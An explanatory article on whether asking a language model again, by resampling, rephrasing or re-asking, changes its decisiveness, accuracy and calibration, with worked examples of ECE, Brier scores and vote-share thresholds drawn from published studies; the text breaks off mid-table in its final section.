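# Whether Asking a Language Model Again Makes It More Decisive or Better Calibrated

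## What decisiveness, calibration and asking again mean

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it usually draws each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. The same question can therefore get different answers. On a hard question, the answer may be "uncertain" or a paragraph that gives no definite answer. People who get such an answer tend to ask again, and so does software. For example, a program that needs a yes or a no for a database field may resend the question until it gets one.

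Asking a model again can change how often it commits to an answer, how often it is right, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. One of these can rise while another falls, so each needs its own name and measure.

*Decisiveness* is how often a model gives one definite answer, or how firmly it words its answers, whether or not they are right. For example, "born in 1961" is more decisive than "possibly born in 1961". *Abstention* means not choosing an answer, such as by replying "Unknown" or "uncertain".

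### One hundred cases, asked twice

Suppose a model gets 100 yes-or-no cases. It gives a definite answer on 60, and 54 of those answers are right. It answers "uncertain" on the other 40.

*Coverage* is the share of cases that get an answer, here 60%. *Selective accuracy* is the accuracy on those cases, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. Plain accuracy, over all 100 cases, is 54%. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call selective accuracy "attempted accuracy" and want it reported next to plain accuracy, because a model can avoid every error by refusing any question it might get wrong.

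Now the user repeats the question for the 40 uncertain cases, in the same conversation and with no new evidence. The model gives a definite answer in 36 of them, and 18 of those answers are right.

| | First ask | After the re-ask |
|---|---|---|
| Definite answers | 60 | 96 |
| Right | 54 | 72 |
| Wrong | 6 | 24 |
| Still "uncertain" | 40 | 4 |
| Selective accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy over all 100 | 54% | 72% |

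Someone who wants a filled-in database will like the right-hand column. Someone who has to act on each answer has four times as many errors to worry about, and the 36 new answers are right half the time, which is what a coin would manage on a yes-or-no question. (With four options to choose from, 50% would be well above chance.)

In this example, the original 60 answers stayed the same, and selective accuracy fell because the added answers were less often correct. In a real conversation, asking again can also produce *flips*, where the model changes its answer from one turn to the next. A flip can make a right answer wrong as easily as it can correct a wrong one.

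### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Suppose also that the model attaches a confidence of 90% to every definite answer. The model can state this number (*verbalized confidence*), a program can compute it from the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer (*sequence likelihood*), or the user can collect many independent answers and count how many agree (*vote share*).

*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a model is perfectly calibrated, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The example model is perfectly calibrated on the first ask, with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy. After the re-ask, its confidence is still 90% but its accuracy is 75%, so it is 15 points overconfident. The whole gap comes from the 36 late answers, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 40 points, which averages out to 15 points over all 96 answers.

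The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in the bin. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses ten bins. In the example, all 96 answers fall in one bin, so ECE is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15.

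The model can bring its ECE to zero simply by attaching 75% to every answer. That figure is 15 points too low for the first 60 answers and 25 points too high for the other 36, so the two errors cancel (60 × 15 = 36 × 25). The score is perfect even though the 75% carries no information about any particular answer. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

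The constant score lacks *discrimination*, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance level. A constant score always gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

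### The Brier score and its parts

The *Brier score* picks up both properties at once. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra that takes it apart. Group the answers by stated confidence. In group $g$ let $c_g$ be the confidence, $a_g$ the accuracy (the share of answers that were right), and $s_g$ the group's share of all answers. A right answer costs $(1-c_g)^2$ and a wrong one costs $c_g^2$. Weighting the two costs by how often each occurs, and rearranging, gives the group's average cost:

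$$a_g(1-c_g)^2 + (1-a_g)\,c_g^2 = (a_g-c_g)^2 + a_g(1-a_g)$$

The term $(a_g-c_g)^2$ is the squared calibration gap. The term $a_g(1-a_g)$ is the mixture of right and wrong that remains inside the group. Write $\bar a$ for the overall share of right answers. Averaged over the groups, the leftover mixture equals the overall mixture $\bar a(1-\bar a)$ minus the spread of the groups' accuracies around $\bar a$. So

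$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_g s_g(a_g-c_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_g s_g(a_g-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Despite its name, the reliability term is best when it is zero. Resolution has a minus sign because higher resolution is better. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits the split to a 1973 paper by Murphy and explains high resolution as higher hit rates in the high-confidence groups.

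Applied to the 96 answers after the re-ask, with three different ways of attaching confidence:

| Confidence attached | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all 96 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 75% to all 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| 90% to the first 60, 50% to the other 36 | 0 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.1875 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

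The answers are identical in all three rows. The middle row is calibrated, but its confidences don't help a user decide which answers to trust. The bottom row has the same ECE, but a user can set aside the answers marked 50% and get 90% accuracy on the rest.

A language model scored on its own answers can change the base uncertainty, because it affects which answers enter the pool. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), which concerns forecasting tournaments, describes base uncertainty as something the forecaster cannot alter, and that holds for someone predicting the weather. For the model, base uncertainty is 0.09 on the first ask, when 90% of 60 answers are right, and 0.1875 after the re-ask. The Brier score on answered cases therefore gets worse even if the model labels every new answer honestly, so comparing it across the two asks without looking at coverage would be a mistake.

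Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, and found that well-calibrated models often discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers. High accuracy did not guarantee good calibration either. GPT-4.1, for example, was accurate but poorly calibrated. Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC figures for factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, as the example model is after its re-ask. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it became negligible only from 0.95 upwards. The exact percentages depend on the simulated confidence distribution, which they matched to one published diagram. With other distributions, a low ECE would still not show which answers to drop.

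### Different ways to ask again

"Ask it again" can mean at least five different procedures, and they do not supply the model with the same information.

A *fresh sample* is a new answer to the same question, generated in a new context that doesn't include earlier answers. Every fresh sample comes from the same distribution, $P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$. Drawing more samples shows how spread out that distribution is but doesn't change it. Agreement among samples measures how stable the answer is, not whether it is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer twenty times out of twenty.

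Rephrasing a question changes its wording but not its meaning. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents each decision problem in eight framings, including an insurance purchase, a bet and a bare ratio of costs. The right action is the same in all eight, so a model that changes its action between framings has reacted to the wording.

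A *re-ask* repeats the question in the same conversation, with the earlier answer still visible and no new evidence. The model now draws from $P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, first answer, follow-up})$, so its first answer and the follow-up are both part of the input. The follow-up may itself hint that the first answer is wrong, since people who ask "Are you sure?" often suspect a mistake. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) tracks accuracy over several re-asks. *Not One Belief* (2026) also fits a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) on the first turn, freezes it, and applies it again after the user's next message.

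In a longer second attempt, the model reasons at greater length before it answers, or criticises and revises a draft. It has the same evidence but does more computation. Any improvement could come from that extra computation, and simply repeating the question for a one-word answer would probably not produce it.

Finally, the user may add evidence, such as a test result, or change the list of permitted answers. Either change makes this a new question. The new evidence may justify a different answer, and removing an "Unknown" option can raise commitment just because the model must pick one of the remaining answers.

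A study can also combine these procedures. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first part of a model's written reasoning and samples ten new continuations from it. The continuations are generated separately, but all ten start from the same partial reasoning.

Whichever procedure someone uses, chance alone will produce some change between two asks. Yamin and colleagues put a number on this. They ask for a probability five times in separate contexts and average the results. Then they open a new context with the same evidence plus the costs of each decision, and ask for the probability once more. If the costs have no effect at all, the expected gap between the new figure and the old average is still

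$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_A^2/5}$$

where $\sigma_C$ is the spread of single answers in the new context and $\sigma_A$ the spread in the old one. If both spreads are 10 percentage points, the gap averages almost 9 points with nothing going on. An experiment that asks once, asks again and reports the difference needs a baseline of this sort.

### What a forced label throws away

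A *forced choice* is an answer format that requires the model to pick one of the listed options, with no way to express doubt. Asking again until the model gives a label has much the same effect. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", and the reader cannot tell from the label which it was.

This matters because the right cut-off depends on what mistakes cost. Let $p$ be the probability that some event will happen, and suppose a decision-maker can act or hold back. Acting when the event was not going to happen is a false positive and costs $C_{fp}$. Holding back when it was going to happen is a false negative and costs $C_{fn}$. The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$, and the expected cost of holding back is $p\,C_{fn}$. Acting is at least as good when

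$$(1-p)\,C_{fp} \le p\,C_{fn} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}$$

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) derives the same rule in odds: choose "yes" when $p/(1-p)$ exceeds the ratio of the two costs.

Yamin and colleagues give the example of a university deciding whether to offer academic support to a struggling student. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worth offering when the dropout risk is above 100/1,100, or 0.091. A risk of 10% is enough, but a model forced to choose a label would almost certainly answer "will not drop out". If the costs are swapped, the threshold becomes 0.909. A risk of 0.99 then justifies support and a risk of 0.51 does not, but both get the label "will drop out". If the label simply names the likelier outcome, it uses a threshold of 0.5, which is correct only when the two mistakes cost the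 same.

In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) told two models, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o mini, in the prompt which kind of mistake was worse. Their interest was partly medical, since the people running a screening program want to miss nobody, while recruiters for a clinical trial want few false inclusions. Warnings against false positives did not work on either of their two datasets. Warnings against false negatives worked on a test of grammatical judgement but not on a dataset of clinical claims.

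They then recovered an adjustable score by instead asking the models many times to compare two cases ("which of these is more likely to be true?"). A chess-style rating system turned the wins and losses into a ranking, and the scores took 10 to 20 rounds of questions to settle. On the clinical claims, Llama's accuracy rose from 49% with plain labels to 82% with the best cut-off on the ranking. That cut-off was chosen using the correct answers, which inflates the result, but the comparisons evidently drew out information that the single label had dropped.

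The threshold also determines whether the re-ask in the 100-case example was worthwhile. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, and "uncertain" scores zero. The first ask scores $54 - 6\lambda$, and the re-ask brings the total to $72 - 24\lambda$. The difference is $18 - 18\lambda$, so asking again raises the score only if a wrong answer loses fewer points than a right one gains. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for this scoring, which is to answer when confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This is the same threshold, with $\lambda$ as the penalty for a wrong answer and 1 as the penalty for withholding a right one.

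They tested whether models follow the rule when the prompt states the penalty, which was as high as 100 points. The models still answered almost every question. Also telling them to base the decision on their own confidence made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised GPT-5 mini's normalised score from −0.54 to −0.09 across penalties of 10 and above.

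That is a large gain, and Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the models had useful confidence signals but did not use them. But all ten models in that comparison still scored below zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question. Their ECE on this benchmark ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, and applying a threshold cannot help much when the probabilities are that far off.

### How decisive models are when left alone

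A re-ask starts from whatever level of decisiveness the model shows unprompted. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) measured this for 16 models on ten datasets. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to split each response into assertions and score how decisively each was worded, from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated moderately well with human ratings, at about 0.67. To measure internal confidence, the researchers collected 20 more responses to the same question and counted how many were consistent with each assertion.

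When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the models often didn't hedge at all, and mean decisiveness was near 1.0 even where the extra responses contradicted the answer. The study's main score is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence, with each level of confidence given equal weight. A model that is always fully decisive has a gap of $1-v$ at confidence $v$, which averages out to one half, so it scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Telling them to hedge raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best prompt for each dataset.

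Liu and colleagues also tried a form of asking again. After the model's first answer, they sent a follow-up message telling it to review its response and reword it to match its confidence. Compared with a simple instruction to hedge, this raised the score for two of the five models, GPT-4o mini (from 0.57 to 0.64) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (from 0.59 to 0.63). It lowered the score for Qwen2.5 7B from 0.58 to 0.53, and the scores for two Llama models stayed about the same.

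These are mostly models from 2024, and none of them writes out long reasoning as later reasoning models do. Gani and colleagues tested the newer type and found much lower decisiveness, with means of 0.72 for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.63 for QwQ-32B. This does not overturn the earlier result, because they scored the reasoning steps rather than the final answers, and a model can express doubt throughout its reasoning but still state its answer without hedging.

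Their more telling comparison holds the underlying model fixed. On a set of graduate-level questions, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.96 for decisiveness, very close to the *MetaFaith* finding, but after training on long reasoning examples it scored 0.58. Its internal confidence, estimated from token probabilities and the model's hidden states, barely changed (0.91 before, 0.93 after). The model's wording became more hesitant although the model was no less confident by that measure, and the match between wording and confidence got worse. The internal confidence figures should be read with some caution, because the study's three ways of estimating it gave considerably different results for the same text.

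Newer models do not seem to have solved the problem in their final answers either. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when unsure. For each phrase a model used, such as "I think" or "it is likely", they computed how well the sentences containing it agreed with repeated samples. This measure allows a model to use phrases in its own way, provided it uses them consistently. Within a dataset, the average confidence levels of different phrases were very close, typically varying by only 8% of the mean for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% for GPT-5. For most models, the order of the phrases by confidence was roughly the same across datasets, but for several, much of that order came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When unhedged sentences were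 left out, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

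## Sampling many fresh answers and counting agreement

Drawing fresh samples and counting how many agree gives a measure of a model's confidence without relying on its wording, which is a poor guide to how sure it is. Of the ways to ask again, this one has the strongest evidence that it improves calibration.

### From repeated answers to a decision

The procedure needs a sampling temperature above zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. A program draws $k$ fresh samples and extracts a short final answer from each, such as a number, an option letter or a diagnosis. It has to treat "26" and "26.00" as the same answer, or differences in formatting will look like uncertainty. The program then counts how many samples gave each answer.

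The simplest score is the vote share, and adopting the most common answer goes by the name *self-consistency*. Two other scores use more of the counts. The top-two gap is the winner's share minus the runner-up's share. Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of samples that gave answer $a$. Entropy is zero when all samples agree and rises as they scatter.

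| How ten answers split | Vote share | Top-two gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 6–4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.23 |

The 6–4 and 6–1–1–1–1 splits have the same vote share, but the gap and entropy rank them in opposite orders. The scattered split looks more confident by the gap, because its top answer leads the runner-up by five votes instead of two, but less confident by entropy, because its votes are spread over five answers instead of two.

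To use entropy as a confidence score, researchers rescale it to run from 0 to 1, but they do this in different ways. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, divide it by the logarithm of the number of different answers the model gave. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, divide it by the logarithm of the number of options in the question. Both then subtract the result from 1. On a question with five options, a 6–4 split scores 0.03 by the first formula and 0.58 by the second, so a threshold taken from one study would make no sense in the other.

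The last step is to choose a threshold for the score, using cases with known answers. The program returns the answer if the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstains or refers the case to a person. A higher threshold usually raises selective accuracy and lowers coverage. Having few samples limits how finely the threshold can be set. With five samples, vote shares come in steps of 0.2, so any threshold above 0.8 requires a unanimous vote.

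### Early results with ambiguous and rephrased questions

The obvious alternative to counting is sequence likelihood, which needs only one answer. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on Google's PaLM in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*. For the counting method, they took the model's answer at temperature zero, sampled ten more at temperature 0.5, and used the fraction that matched the first answer as the confidence score.

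They were mainly interested in questions with more than one reading. For example, the answer to "Where does the new fallout game take place?" depends on which game the person means. For the ambiguous sets, the prompt showed the model how to write out one interpretation and then answer it. The table gives results for the original PaLM and for Flan-PaLM, a version tuned to follow instructions. "Coverage at 80%" is the largest share of questions, starting with the highest-confidence ones, on which accuracy stays at 80% or more.

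| Model and questions | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, agreement | ECE, likelihood | ECE, agreement | Coverage at 80%, likelihood | Coverage at 80%, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, unambiguous search queries | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| PaLM, trivia | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.205 | 0.052 | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| PaLM, ambiguous queries | 0.731 | 0.821 | 0.316 | 0.120 | 17.4% | 26.2% |
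| Flan-PaLM, unambiguous search queries | 0.833 | 0.797 | 0.098 | 0.137 | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| Flan-PaLM, ambiguous queries | 0.698 | 0.794 | 0.356 | 0.137 | 27.3% | 52.9% |

On clear questions, counting had no consistent advantage over likelihood, which was the better score for Flan-PaLM on both AUROC and ECE. Counting was much better on ambiguous questions, probably in part because likelihood is the probability of one exact string of tokens. An interpretation can be worded in dozens of ways, so each string may be improbable even if they all lead to the same answer, whereas counting final answers groups those strings together.

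Cole and colleagues also asked the model whether its own answer was true. On the unambiguous queries, this gave an AUROC of 0.712 and an ECE of 0.242, worse than either alternative. They then tested sampling with fewer samples. On the ambiguous queries, three samples gave an AUROC of 0.769, five gave 0.801 and ten gave 0.821.

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, varied the question instead of the sampling. They set the model to always give its single most likely output, had it reword each question ten times, and took the vote share over the ten answers. Of the several rewording styles they tried, substituting synonyms and making the question more long-winded helped most. They tested three small open models on three sets of multiple-choice science questions.

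On one of these sets, ARC-Challenge, rephrasing with synonyms lowered Mistral 7B's ECE from 0.258 to 0.12 and raised its AUROC from 0.5 to 0.846. The original baseline was easy to beat because it treated every answer as 100% certain, which makes the ECE equal to the error rate. Rephrasing also beat token probabilities, a stronger baseline, which gave Mistral an ECE of 0.252 and an AUROC of 0.741 on the same questions.

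Using synonym versions also lowered accuracy. Mistral got 74.2% right on the original wording but 61.9% by majority vote over the synonym versions. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question. On the easier ARC set, the loss outweighed the gain, so the Brier score worsened from 0.269 to 0.297. (They sum the score over all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2.) A user could probably avoid this loss by keeping the answer to the original wording and using the rewordings only to score it, much as Cole and colleagues did with their temperature-zero answer.

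### Sample consistency, paraphrases and instability

Lyu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 11 models and nine datasets of reasoning problems, mostly arithmetic word problems and multi-step questions. They drew 40 samples per question. For GPT-4, vote share gave an average Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.154 when the model described its confidence in words and 0.181 when it gave a percentage. For the largest Llama model, vote share scored 0.154 and token probabilities 0.252. The choice between vote share, entropy and top-two gap mattered much less, with GPT-4's scores for the three within 0.005 of each other.

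Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. In a test with GPT-3.5 on four datasets, the Brier score fell steeply at first and usually levelled off after 15 to 20 samples. Lyu and colleagues consider three to five samples enough for a much better estimate than a single answer.

They also found that instruction tuning worsened Mistral 7B's Brier score, which rose from 0.183 to 0.216 when vote share was used as the confidence. They interpreted this as damage to calibration, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy, so the rise alone doesn't show how much calibration worsened.

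In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to use a fixed number of samples, repeating one wording of a question or spreading the samples over paraphrases. One paraphrase of "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" asks who succeeded Balfour. They measured disagreement by turning each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computing how far the vectors spread. They call what they measure calibration, but they report AUROC, which measures discrimination.

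| GPT-3.5 | 6 samples, one wording | 6 samples, six wordings | 12 samples, one wording | 12 samples, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.790 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Search queries | 0.668 | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.720 |

Six samples spread across six wordings did at least as well as twelve samples of one wording. Paraphrasing did not lower accuracy in this study, though it did in Yang and colleagues' work.

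The gain depended on the model's training. On trivia questions with 12 samples, using six wordings instead of one raised the chat version of Llama 2 from 0.792 to 0.836, but the base version only from 0.875 to 0.881. The chat version's answers also varied more between paraphrases. Cox and colleagues conclude that post-training made the model more sensitive to exact wording. That would explain why repeating a single wording understates its uncertainty, since that wording influences all the samples in the same way.

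These models are all old now. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They sampled five answers from each model to each of 130 prompts, for a total of 520 prompt-model pairs. Their score, *answer instability*, is the entropy of the five answers.

The five answers agreed in 421 pairs, and 40 of those answers (9.5%) were wrong. They disagreed in the other 99 pairs, and the majority answer was wrong in 61 of them (61.6%). Any disagreement was therefore a strong sign that the majority answer was wrong. A program that answered only when all five answers agreed would have had 81.0% coverage and 90.5% selective accuracy, compared with about 81% accuracy if it had answered every pair.

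Arana and colleagues report that these figures stayed the same for every entropy threshold up to 0.5, and they recommend any value below 0.6. The figures didn't change because, with five samples, a 4–1 split has an entropy of just over 0.50 and only a unanimous vote has less. Raising the threshold to 0.6 included the 4–1 splits, which increased coverage to 94.2% but reduced accuracy to 84.2%. This implies that only about 32 of the 69 added answers were right. Vote share therefore ranked the answers well but was poorly calibrated, since answers with 80% of the votes were right less than half the time.

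Part of the test makes the method look better than it is. Thirty of the prompts set a rule for the output, such as writing a sentence without digits. For these, the program recorded whether each response obeyed the rule, so it was counting verdicts on correctness rather than answers. AUROC was 0.963 on these prompts, compared with 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on arithmetic. The two lower scores are better guides to how well the method works when no program can check the answer.

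### Two medical tests

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) used agreement to decide which cases a doctor should see in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*. In their simulation, one model acts as the physician and another as the patient. The physician model questions the patient, orders tests, and submits one diagnosis with its reasoning. The main benchmark has 551 cases from hospital records, covering seven conditions such as appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. In most experiments the physician was GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model that a hospital can run on its own machines.

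They repeated every encounter from the start, normally five times. A small separate model converted each diagnosis into a vector, and they scored agreement by the average cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) over all pairs of runs, not by vote share. This handles free-text diagnoses, where the same condition may have several names. The score separated right from wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the probability of the diagnosis tokens.

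Without a filter, the system was right in 90.6% of cases. With a threshold of 0.90 on the agreement score, the results depended on the number of runs:

| Runs per case | Coverage | Accuracy on retained cases | Errors among retained cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7% | 97.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 49.4% | 98.9% | 3 |
| 10 | 46.3% | 99.6% | 1 |

More runs make the filter stricter because they expose cases that looked stable by luck. If a diagnosis comes up in 80% of runs, three runs will all give it 51% of the time, but ten runs will all give it only 11% of the time. The results for five and ten runs differ by only two errors, though, so another set of cases could easily give somewhat different figures.

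Five runs use about five times as many tokens as one. The filter also sends doctors many cases that the system had already diagnosed correctly, 230 of the 279 it referred at five runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm of missing a pulmonary embolism compares with the value of a doctor's time.

The most persuasive result comes from a stress test in which Zhang and colleagues removed the patient's history from the simulation, leaving the patient model to make up symptoms. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. The agreement score also fell sharply, but it was still generally higher for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.875. Token probability changed much less, and in the pneumonia cases it rose while accuracy fell.

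A threshold chosen on one set of cases didn't carry over to another. On 990 published case reports, with the model Qwen-3.5 as physician, the AUROC was 0.719. The best accuracy at any threshold was 89.9%, with 32.0% coverage. Changing the small model that produces the vectors could also raise coverage at a threshold of 0.85 from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy.

Some errors remained at every threshold. In one, the model diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient who had an overactive parathyroid gland. Both conditions can raise blood calcium, and the model kept giving the same plausible diagnosis. Other apparent errors came from the answer key. One patient's radiology report described epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, and the model diagnosed it every time. The hospital's coding system had no code for it, so the record listed diverticulitis.

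The radiology study by Han and colleagues had less favourable results. They ran four models 20 times on each of 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from a Korean ultrasound society, which included images and a line or two about the patient. They also asked the models for a confidence from 0 to 100% with every answer.

| Model | Accuracy, first answer | Accuracy, majority of 20 | ECE, vote share | ECE, entropy score | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, vote share |
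|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 72.3% | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.216 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 68.1% | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.172 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 55.3% | 0.304 | 0.266 | 0.284 | 0.668 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 46.8% | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.436 | 0.577 |

(Stated confidence here is the average over the runs that gave the majority answer.)

Vote share was better calibrated than stated confidence for Gemini and GPT-4o, and worse for GPT-5 and Claude. With only 94 cases, the error margins are wide, so none of these four differences is reliable. The entropy score did better than vote share for all four models. That may be mainly because vote share was too high for these models and the entropy score is lower for most splits. For example, a 16–4 split has a vote share of 0.80 but an entropy score of 0.69.

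Han and colleagues prefer a combined measure, which multiplies each answer's share of the votes by the average confidence the model stated for it and takes the highest product. This measure had the lowest ECE for three of the models, including 0.098 for GPT-5, and the highest AUROC for Gemini, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. They devised it after seeing the data, so it still needs testing on new cases. It also lowers the scores further, because it multiplies the vote share by an average confidence below 1.

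GPT-4o shows how the method can fail. Its 20 answers agreed about as well as Gemini's did, yet fewer than half of its majority answers were right. If all its calibration errors were due to overconfidence, its ECE of 0.413 means that its vote share averaged about 88%. Its AUROC of 0.577 was not significantly better than chance.

Speed is another obstacle. GPT-5 took about 70 seconds to answer a case once and nearly half an hour to answer it 20 times in a row. Han and colleagues think that about ten runs would be enough.

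### What a majority vote throws away

A program that collects 11 answers and reports only the most common one loses information in the same way as a forced label, because it reports a 7 to 4 vote for "yes" as just "yes".

Take a question with two options and suppose that each sample, independently, has a 60% chance of being right. The majority of 11 is right whenever at least six samples are:

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,11-j} \approx 0.75$$

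Voting has raised accuracy from 60% to 75%. If each sample instead has a 40% chance of being right, the two probabilities in the sum are exchanged, and voting lowers accuracy from 40% to about 25%. With 101 samples, accuracy would be about 98% in the first case and 2% in the second.

In both cases the program returns one definite answer, and the person reading it cannot tell which kind of question it was. Voting always makes the output more decisive. It makes the output more accurate only where the model already leans the right way. (With more than two options, the right answer needs to be the most common one, not to have more than half the votes.)

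The vote share doesn't show which way the model leans either, because the winning side gets 65% of the votes on average in both versions of the example. But a share of 65% does show that the model's answers are divided, and a threshold would probably send the question to a person.

On the ultrasound cases, voting raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by about six percentage points. The changes for the other three models, including a two-point drop for Gemini, were small enough to be due to chance. Han and colleagues point out that voting corrects few errors when a model consistently repeats them.

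### Why ten repeats are worth fewer than two

The calculation with 11 samples treated all the questions as equally hard. Real questions differ in difficulty, and a model that gets one wrong the first time tends to get it wrong again. Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$ between two answers to the same question. At $\rho = 0$, a mistake in one sample doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely, while at $\rho = 1$ all the samples are copies of each other.

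Let each answer have variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ answers contains $n$ variance terms and $n(n-1)$ covariance terms, each of size $\rho\sigma^2$, so its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\Bigr) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

An average of $m$ independent answers has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

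$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, ten repeats are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent answers. More repeats cannot raise this number above $1/\rho$, or about 1.67.

Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured this correlation in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They tested seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 250 items that human annotators had already labelled. Each item had a question and a proposed solution, and the model had to decide whether the solution agreed with the reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompt conditions, for a total of 52,500 judgments. The conditions were a standard prompt, the same prompt with a request to rate the difficulty, and a version that left out the reference answer.

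On the 150 items that were evenly split between right and wrong solutions, $\rho$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Three models under the standard prompt show the range:

| Model | $\rho$ | 3 repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
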